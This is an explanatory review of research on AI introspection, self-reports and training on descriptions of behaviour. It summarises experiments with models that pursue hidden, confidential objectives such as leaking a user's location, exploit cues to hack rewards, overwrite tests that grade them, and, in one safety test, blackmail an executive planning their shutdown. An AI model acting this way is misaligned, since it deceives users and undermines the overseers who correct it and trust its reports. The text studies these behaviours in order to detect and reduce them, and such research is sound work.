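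### Describing a tendency learned from examples

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, using examples that did not describe the code as insecure. When they asked the model about itself, its answer was "The code I write is insecure."

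*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied how this ability develops. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had a set of weights for the attributes, but the training data included only the resulting choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it gave to each attribute.

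After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become much better at describing its preferences, although nobody had trained it to do so.

This is unusually direct evidence about whether self-knowledge weakens a learned tendency, and here it did not. As the model's reports became more accurate, its choices followed the hidden preferences more closely. However, training was still reinforcing those choices, the model was never shown its own reports when it chose, and it had no reason to resist the preferences. A model that describes a tendency as a fault might act differently later in the same conversation.

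The ability to report a preference also seems to depend on where in the network it is stored. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the model that reported accurately depended on layers 5 or 6 earlier than the model that did not. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made the reports much more accurate than training all 40. The researchers think a preference has to be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. Two models could therefore make the same choices for the same reasons, but only one might be able to report them.

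### Whether a model has special access to itself

People usually know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat, whereas everyone else has to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others do not have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) formulates the hypothesis that a language model, if suitably prompted or trained, can access internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. If so, the model would have an advantage in explaining itself.

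In *Looking Inward* (2024), as described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of that behaviour. The first model's predictions of its own behaviour were more accurate than the second model's, which suggests that it used information its behaviour did not reveal. But a model may be able to predict its answer by partly working it out, which would not require it to know why it gives that answer.

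Other experiments found no such advantage. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models to judge sentences, for example whether they were grammatical, and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Atkinson and colleagues add that any apparent advantage was mostly due to similarity between models. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models, perhaps because they relied on visible features of the text.

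*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This seems fair, because the experiments test different kinds of information, so their results needn't agree.

The dispute over privileged access matters more for the reliability of self-reports than for a goal's influence. An assistant without such access may still infer its bias from past bookings and choose differently as a result. Having privileged access does not guarantee that an assistant will act on it.

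Atkinson and colleagues propose a way to test a model's report about its choices without judging the report's content. If the report reflects the real basis of the choices, the same parts of the network should matter when the model chooses and when it reports. The researchers estimate how important each part is for each task, then calculate how similar the two sets of scores are. For example, scores of (3, 4, 0) for choosing and (4, 3, 0) for reporting have a similarity of 0.96. If the scores for reporting were (0, 0, 5), the similarity would be zero.

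They applied this to 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose about equally well, but only one reported accurately. Average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched off most of the trained parts, keeping only those that mattered for one task, and then tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

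The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't yet show whether an individual model is introspecting. All the accurate reporters were also built on the late-training model and all the inaccurate ones on the early-training model, so some other difference between those two models may have contributed. Even a perfect score would show only that choosing and reporting share a cause, not that the model can use its report to change its choice.

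### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a set of internal representations that a model uses for reporting and for some of its reasoning. They call it the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each input number affects each output number. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

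The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding directions in a model's activations that tend to make it output a particular word, either immediately or later. Suppose moving an activation in one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 3, 1 and 2 points in three contexts, an average of 2. Another direction raises it by 6 points in one context and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, an average of zero. The lens would pick out the first direction because it raises the word's score across contexts.

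More precisely, the researchers calculate one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the final layer, which the model's usual output step converts into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is poised to output, whether or not it does.

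The J-space typically contains about 25 active word directions at any moment and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the outside part, which had about 93% of the variance.

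The J-space also carries intermediate steps in reasoning. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8" without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

### What ablating the J-space impairs

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every position in the text, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than just block those words.

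With the strongest version of the ablation, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 became much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. But it remained fluent and was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were acceptable and extracting answers from a passage. Its performance in mathematics suffered much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate steps.

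A model can use the same information inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, so a word's presence there does not prove that the model is using it for the current task.

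Another experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. The model continued them with line breaks in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping the directions that represent numbers made no difference. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The model had been using the line length to regulate its output without that information entering the J-space, so reporting is not a necessary step in regulation.

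Information in the J-space can also affect how a model behaves in a safety test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. After the researchers ablated the directions for such words, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test apparently helped restrain the model, though even after the ablation it usually refused on ethical grounds. The main text compares these runs only with unedited ones, so general disruption from the ablation could explain some of the attempts.

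A conflict can register in the J-space without changing the model's behaviour. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then made it begin an answer with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they made it begin with a factual error or an implausible claim about someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time, so it was evidently able to correct itself.

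### A goal that acts outside the J-space

The Anthropic researchers also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The objective therefore leaves a trace in the J-space, but as with "Spanish", this does not establish that the objective acts through that trace. The main text reports no experiment that ablates the two words and counts the exploited biases again. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might become practised enough to bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

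None of these experiments told a model about a learned goal and then measured the goal's influence, so what they imply for disclosure is an inference. Suppose the hotel assistant has made so many bookings that it picks its favourite chain without using the J-space. A note about the bias would probably put words such as "bias" into the J-space, and the assistant might then describe the bias correctly and take it into account when discussing hotels. But its bookings might not change, just as the model continued in Spanish while the J-space represented the language as French. This would match the invented hotel results, where the true note worked in chats but not in bookings.

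The division may not be so strict. Line lengths entered the J-space when a question required them, so asking the assistant to compare prices before each booking might make it use the J-space for a decision it would otherwise make automatically. Training can also change what enters the J-space. In counterfactual reflection training, the researchers taught a model what to say if interrupted and asked about its principles, and it became more honest even without interruptions.

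The lens also finds only concepts with single-token names, so a goal that seems to lie outside the J-space may just lack such a name. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and calling a behaviour "automatic" because it survives the ablation does not explain why it survived.

Researchers could test the inference on the hotel assistant and its twin by ablating the J-space in both models and measuring the goal's influence (I) in chats and in bookings. If the influence fell sharply in chats but stayed near 50 points in bookings, the goal would be acting on bookings largely outside the J-space, as measured by the lens. They could then restore the J-space and add the true note to the prompt. If the note reduced the influence in bookings as much as in chats, acting outside the J-space would not have protected the goal from disclosure, and the inference would be wrong.

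## Models trained to report or explain their own behaviour

A model that denies having a goal may still be able to describe it, and developers can try to train it to admit to the goal more often. How often a model admits to a goal is separate from how much the goal influences its behaviour. Researchers can measure both before and after the training, but the audits did not.

### Owning up to a hidden objective

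Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) ran the most direct test in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, using a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 high-school questions and used each one in two conversations. In one, the model answers correctly and then says yes when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and then says no. None of the 770 conversations mentions goals or secrets.

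They then gave the model four long tasks. For each task, the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, contained a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model booked travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly sent the user's location to an outside email address. In the other two, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or to pass on a suspicious link. The researchers collected 20 runs of each task with the hidden objective and 20 without it, and questioned the model after each run.

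They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) with recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a model admits to 98 of 100 hidden objectives and to one that it does not have, its precision is 98/99, its recall is 0.98 and its F1 score is about 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when the researchers asked it directly, so it scored 0. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.98 on average. In a longer interrogation, the fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

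The training did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 completed the hidden objectives, with completion rates between 45% and 100%. Completion is a reasonable proxy for influence here, because a model without the objective would presumably have little reason to book only the most expensive airline. This suggests that the model kept pursuing its objective even though it had become far more candid about it.

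The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, such as the disappearance of the objective, but its samples are too small to rule out a modest one. If a model completed an objective in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 48% to 85%. Even with all four tasks pooled (80 runs per model), a fall from 70% to 60% would usually go undetected.

The model finished the task before anyone questioned it, so its admission could not have affected what it had done. The experiment shows that training a model to confess did not make it behave much better before it was questioned. To find out whether confessing itself changes behaviour, researchers would have to question the model halfway through a task and let it continue.

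The biggest limitation is that the objectives came from the prompt, so a model could report one by repeating its instructions. GPT-4.1 seems to have done roughly this, since it admitted to objectives whether or not it had completed them. This falls well short of introspection, which requires a report to depend on an internal state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an objective acquired in training might work differently, and that a model might pursue one without being able to describe it.

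The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its system prompt when the prompt conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). The model may therefore have become more candid partly because it was less likely to follow the instruction to keep quiet, though the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

Their other experiments suggest that the model had learned to say what it believed. In one, they supplied the wrong answers and trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, so it did not learn to make the mistakes. This version revealed no details of its hidden objective on any task. In another, they used very hard questions that the model confidently got wrong. Training it to label its answers true or false according to the facts had little effect on its honesty about hidden objectives. Training it to label them according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much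 of the original training's effect.

The researchers separated candour from influence most clearly by having one model do the tasks and another report on them. The original GPT-4.1, unchanged by the fine-tuning, carried out the tasks. The researchers then showed the records to the fine-tuned copy and questioned it as if it had done the work. The copy detected the hidden objectives almost as well as before, although it revealed fewer details and was more easily distracted by an innocent cover story.

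### Admitting that a hint decided the answer

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied a tendency that a model acquires in training. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice exam questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or stray data that appears to leak the answer. The model almost never mentioned in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) that a cue had swayed it.

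The researchers first looked for questions where the cue changed the model's answer but its reasoning didn't acknowledge this. They had another model edit the reasoning from the version without the cue so that it acknowledged the cue's influence and ended with the cued answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on these edited examples, along with others in which the cue had made no difference, a method they call verbalisation fine-tuning.

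The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a faulty reward to three versions of Llama: the original, the one with verbalisation fine-tuning, and one they had trained to ignore cues. On questions with a cue, the model earned the reward only by giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to, so the training encouraged it to exploit cues.

They kept track of two rates. The cue influence rate is how often the cue determines the model's answer, and the verbalisation rate is how often the model says so when it does. Together they give the share of all answers that are unadmitted exploits:

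unadmitted exploits = (1 − verbalisation rate) × cue influence rate

The table gives average rates, in percent, for cues that did not appear in the fine-tuning. Each cell shows the rate before and then after reinforcement learning.

| Version of Llama | Exploits the cue | Admits it when it does | Unadmitted exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 → over 99 | 8 → 11 | 9 → 88 |
| Trained to ignore cues | 2.5 → over 99 | 4 → 1 | 2.5 → 99 |
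| Trained to admit cues | about 10.5 → over 99 | 43 → 94 | 6 → 6 |

The 10.5% is a rough estimate from the other two rates in its row, and it is consistent with the researchers' remark that verbalisation fine-tuning slightly increased the use of cues.

The last column shows that the training prevented nearly all the *concealed* reward hacking, but it left the influence of the learned tendency to exploit cues about the same. If we treat each version before reinforcement learning as its own twin, that influence is about 89 percentage points in both the original and the version that admits to exploiting cues.

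The reward pushed every version's use of the cues to the maximum, so a small reduction from training the model to admit them would not have shown. Even training the model to ignore cues, which targeted the behaviour directly, did not help in the end. Turpin and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a second run, which left three of the seven cues out of the reinforcement learning. The models still learned to use these three cues, but not every time, so a difference could be detected. The version trained to admit cues followed them 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the original and 68% for the version trained to ignore them. Its rate of unadmitted exploits was much lower, at 15% against 63% and 66%.

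These admissions came before the answer, unlike GPT-4.1's. The model wrote that a cue was swaying it and then gave the cued answer anyway, so it failed a harder test of whether a model can use an accurate account of its own bias to resist that bias. However, it had been trained on examples that acknowledged a cue and then followed it. A model trained on examples that acknowledged the cue and then rejected it might behave quite differently, but the improvement could come from practice at rejecting cues as much as from the acknowledgement.

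The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely claimed that a cue had influenced it when the cue had not. By the end, it reported a cue almost every time, often in a stock phrase about having a hint. These reports were usually true, since the cue nearly always decided the answer, but an admission that appears almost every time gives an investigator little information about any particular case.

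Turpin and colleagues note that their method could increase misbehaviour. Llama did not need to reason in writing to follow a simple cue, but a more complicated exploit might require written reasoning. A model that has learned to discuss exploits might then find some it would otherwise have missed.

A related method explicitly aims to separate candour from behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what the first model would have answered without the cue. They rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. Reasoning would mislead the second model if it hid the cue's influence or blamed a cue that had made no difference.

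They scored the second model by the geometric mean of how often it detected a cue's influence and how often it correctly found none. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Hase and Potts take no position on which evidence a model should rely on, and say that a model trained this way may defer to supposed professors as much as before. Training a model to report cues that drew it towards an answer also did not make it better at reporting cues that steered it away from one.

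Researchers at OpenAI have trained a model to confess after it answers. The model fills in a structured report that lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, judges whether it met them, and mentions anything it is unsure about. The confessions became more accurate over a reinforcement-learning run, but the researchers did not repeat the run without the confession training. They expect that accuracy would have stayed flat, but it might also have risen, because a model that learns to exploit a grader may get better at recognising exploits. The second run would also show how often the model misbehaves without confession training, which is needed to judge whether the training reduces the influence of the model's learned objectives.

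### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoided this problem by training one copy of the model to explain another, fixed copy. This is a sensible way to study the accuracy of explanations, but because the fixed copy's behaviour cannot change, the design cannot show whether interpreting a model's objectives reduces their influence.

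In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) let the behaviour change and measured it. In their main experiment, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They could check each explanation by removing the hint and running the question again. Without training, the model's explanations were right 14% to 18% of the time, even with a few examples in the prompt.

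They trained the model on explanations of its original behaviour, using an objective with two parts:

L = explanation error + λ × behavioural drift

The explanation error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct explanation. The drift term, called a behavioural regulariser, measures how much the model's answers to the exam questions differ from the original model's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the original model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.8 and another answer 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. λ sets the weight of the drift term. It was 1 in the main experiment, and setting it to 0 turns the regulariser off.

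The regulariser reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers B in both cases after training, that explanation is no longer correct. In such cases, the model usually gave the new, correct explanation, even though it had been trained on the old one. Its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The corresponding figures were 82% in a test of moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% in a test of when it would refuse requests.

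Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of it. The copy matched that behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the drifted model had an advantage in explaining itself.

To see why, they looked for activations that affect both the answer and the explanation. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They then copied activations from one question into the other, one layer and text position at a time. As in causal tracing, they measured each copy's effect as a fraction, in this case how much of the gap between the two questions' output scores it closed. They calculated this separately for the model's answer and its explanation.

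Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original. So when copying an activation moved the answer, it tended to move the explanation in the same direction. We would expect this if both depend on the same earlier computation, and it helps explain how the explanations stay up to date. But as with Atkinson and colleagues' test, a shared cause is not evidence that the explanation affects the answer.

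The researchers also compared the explanation with the model's answer to the question *without* the hint, and this result was less clear. Copying activations produced a correlation in one direction but not the other, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

### Whether learning to explain weakened the tendency

The drift is the most relevant result of this experiment because it shows that something about explanation training changed how the model dealt with hints. With the regulariser, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 86% of questions during training. Without the regulariser, the figure fell to about 54%, almost entirely because answers to questions with a hint changed.

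Guo and colleagues do not say whether the unregularised model came to follow hints more or less. In the regularised model, each category of behaviour kept roughly its original share, which suggests that the model changed its answers to individual questions but followed hints about as often overall. They illustrate the method with a model that stops following a hint, but this is an example of how explanations can go out of date, not a finding about whether the model followed hints more or less.

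Even if the unregularised model did follow hints less often, this would not look much like insight, because its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

Another of their experiments comes close to comparing true with false disclosure. At every training step, they wrote new explanations of the model's current behaviour and made a chosen share of them correct and the rest wrong. The model learned to explain itself when at least 70% of the explanations were correct, and failed at 60% or below. Yet its behaviour matched the original model's on about half the questions whatever the share of correct explanations, so the change in behaviour was probably a side effect of the fine-tuning. However, the match rate doesn't measure the direction of the change. True explanations might have moved the model away from hints while false ones changed its behaviour at random,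 and the match rate would look the same in both cases.

The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen on only 53% of the questions. Qwen did not start to behave more like Llama, and its behaviour still matched the original Qwen's about 80% of the time. Its explanations became less accurate overall but continued to fit its own behaviour best. The regulariser held Qwen's behaviour in place throughout, so this is weak evidence about what false self-descriptions would do on their own.

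In practice, developers would train a model to explain itself alongside much other training. Guo and colleagues tried this by also training a model on warm, empathetic replies, which makes models more sycophantic. The model's answers drifted despite the regulariser, and its explanations changed to match. A developer could therefore end up with a model that agrees with users more readily and accurately reports which of its answers depend on a user's hint. Such reports would be a useful warning, but the model's ability to give them did not stop its behaviour from changing.

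None of these training methods rewarded a model for acting less on the tendency it reported. Li and colleagues' examples of honesty contained no hidden objectives, Turpin and colleagues' edited examples ended with the cued answer, and Guo and colleagues' regulariser penalised any change in behaviour. It would therefore have been surprising if learning to report a tendency had, on its own, made a model act on it less. The results do not show what would happen if a model had both an accurate account of its tendency and a good reason to resist it.

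Admitting a goal can still reduce the harm it does, because other people can act on the admission. Suppose developers train the hotel assistant to admit its bias, and it goes on recommending the favoured chain to 60 of every 100 customers when a cheaper hotel would suit them equally well. If it tells 50 of those 60 about the bias, and half of those 50 look elsewhere, only 35 will end up at the chain. The goal's influence on the assistant is still 50 percentage points, because the assistant still recommends the chain to 60% of customers and its twin still recommends it to 10%.

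## Models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour

Customers can act on a model's admission of bias, but a published account of the bias may also affect the model itself. If an auditor posts a report on the hotel assistant's bias online, the developers may later collect it with other web text and train the assistant's next version on it. The training text would then describe the bias, even if no prompt ever mentions it.

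### Acting on facts that are not in the prompt

In out-of-context reasoning, a model's answer depends on facts from its training documents that do not appear in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment with invented chatbots. Researchers fine-tuned a model on text describing a chatbot called Pangolin that replies in German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the prompt did not ask for it. The original paper, *Taken out of context* (2023), used seven such chatbots, each with its own task, and paraphrased each description in 300 ways. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions.

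*Tell, don't show* (2023) distinguishes two ways that training on descriptions could affect a model's behaviour. The model might recall a fact and reason from it while answering, or it might work out the fact's consequences during training, so that they are already in its weights. Neither requires the model to write its reasoning down, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss both.

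A description can also make later training more effective. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, then trained it in several rounds to behave like one of them. The model showed more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour if it had first been trained on the description.

### Documents about a model that cheats

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions of Anthropic's model Claude could change how often it hacks rewards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents. The pro-hacking set describes Claude as wanting to maximise reward above all else and hacking whenever it can. The anti-hacking set describes Claude as putting the user's intent first and never hacking. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations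 of it. Both sets use words about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so any difference in their effects should come from their claims rather than their vocabulary.

The researchers trained base versions of Claude Haiku and of a series of internal models, labelled by size, on one set or the other. They then gave the models office-style tasks that invited some cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. A classifier judged whether each answer met a criterion for reward hacking, such as exaggerating the phone's features. The models also reasoned on a scratchpad, which the prompt described as hidden from oversight, and a classifier checked it for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

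The table gives the results for the two most capable models, as percentages of answers.

| Model and measure | Before | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The pro-hacking documents nearly doubled XL's rate of reward hacking, and the anti-hacking documents cut it by about a quarter. The gap between the two versions was 5.6 percentage points for XL and 4.3 for Haiku. Some criteria for reward hacking were loose, such as whether an answer used overly complex or pretentious language, which a well-behaved model might also use.

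Some of the other sizes were exceptions. The pro-hacking documents did not increase reward hacking in the L model, and the researchers do not know why. The anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in the S model, perhaps because that model struggled with the tasks in general. About 10% to 15% of its answers were irrelevant or went off task, before and after training.

Reward-seeking reasoning became more common after training on either set of documents. Hu and colleagues think this is because some anti-hacking documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The rise was genuine in the XL model, but the apparent rise in the S model came from false positives, in which the model recalled facts from the documents without applying them to the task. After training on documents saying that Claude never cheats, XL cheated less but reasoned more about reward.

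It is unclear how much of the effect came from the description of Claude. The pro-hacking documents also claim that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit and that exploiting them is the most efficient way to earn reward, while the anti-hacking documents claim the opposite. A model might cheat more because it has learned that cheating earns reward, regardless of what it has learned about its character. Separating these explanations would require documents that describe Claude's character without making claims about the training environments.

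### How much later training removed

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers, which should leave other behaviour mostly unchanged. The pro-hacking version was more deceptive and more likely to give users answers that matched their politics. It also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without documents and 0.01% for the anti-hacking version.

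Most of these effects disappeared after more realistic training, which was either supervised training on example conversations or one of several forms of reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or became indistinguishable from it. Deception returned to the usual level in all but one case, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind of training, though some may be noise. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

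A model that behaves well after such training may still differ from other models in what it learns next. In another experiment, the researchers gave models supervised training that left very little reward-seeking reasoning, then put them in a simple environment that rewarded both hacks and honest solutions. All the models hacked more, but those that had earlier read the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward much more often. This fits Imran and colleagues' finding that a description can affect the results of later training.

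Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results a colleague presents at a lab meeting. The experiment also used an unusually large volume of documents, all placed together at the end of pretraining. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, whereas an audit report might be a few thousand words among trillions.

### What a true report might do

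These results matter for interpretability because developers do not control everything people write about their models. If describing an unwanted tendency can strengthen it, an accurate report that enters the training data might not weaken the goal it describes, and might strengthen it.

The documents were fictional, and neither set was accurate. XL met the criteria for hacking in 4.7% of its answers, so "always" and "never" were both false. The documents also didn't report anything that researchers had found in the model's activations. If a model's behaviour simply moves towards whatever its training text describes, an exaggerated report would make the behaviour more common, an understated one would make it rarer, and an accurate one would leave it about the same. Explaining a goal accurately would then do little to weaken it, and developers who wanted less reward hacking would do better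 to publish falsely reassuring reports than accurate ones.

It is probably too simple to assume that a model trained on a report about one of its tendencies would learn only the tendency. A real report would usually call the tendency a fault and might explain how to avoid it, and the model could learn that too.

### Text about AI in general

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of descriptions of AI systems in general by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

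The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and had written documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action.

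| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The bad examples had a small effect, and only on scenarios that resembled them. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly mean that the model became less discriminating. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios without matching documents. Many of them show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, so they demonstrate how to make the decision as well as describing AI favourably.

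After all four models had the same assistant training, the one trained on text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The result counts against the worry that descriptions of a fault will entrench it. But when the researchers added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment persisted after assistant training. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, and two-option questions are a limited guide to how a model would act.

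### Warnings and excuses in the documents

If developers cannot keep a description out of the training data, they might try to change how it presents the behaviour. One informal experiment, reported in a *research note on negated reward hacking*, used documents about ways to cheat on coding tests. Each document began and ended with a warning that its contents were false. When asked about reward hacking, a small Qwen model trained on these documents mentioned the cheats much more often than a copy that had not been trained on them. So did a model trained on the same documents without the warnings.

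Both kinds of model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, at similar though variable rates, while models that had read no documents did not. But they cheated by copying the expected answers into the code, a trick that was not in the documents. The models without documents also spent much of their training learning to keep their reasoning short, which left less time to discover any cheat. With two runs per group, this is weak evidence about the propensity to cheat, but better evidence that a warning does not stop a model from learning the text that follows it.

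In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to excuse reward hacking instead. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their training environments. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack rewards without becoming harmful in other ways, as happens with inoculation prompting, which puts a similar message in the prompt during training. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI.

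### Training a model on its own record

The experiments so far used invented descriptions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used descriptions closer to the truth, fine-tuning four models on records of their own measured behaviour. They used a large set of questions in which the answer that endorses a behaviour is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". For each behaviour, they calculated how much more often a model endorsed it when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". For example, a model that endorsed risk-taking 70% of the time when the endorsing answer was "yes" and 50% when it was "no" would have a gap of 0.20.

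They then showed each model several questions of one kind and asked how many times out of 100 it would say yes to questions like these. Each model was trained to answer with its real rate. The models became much better at predicting their own gaps on types of behaviour left out of the training.

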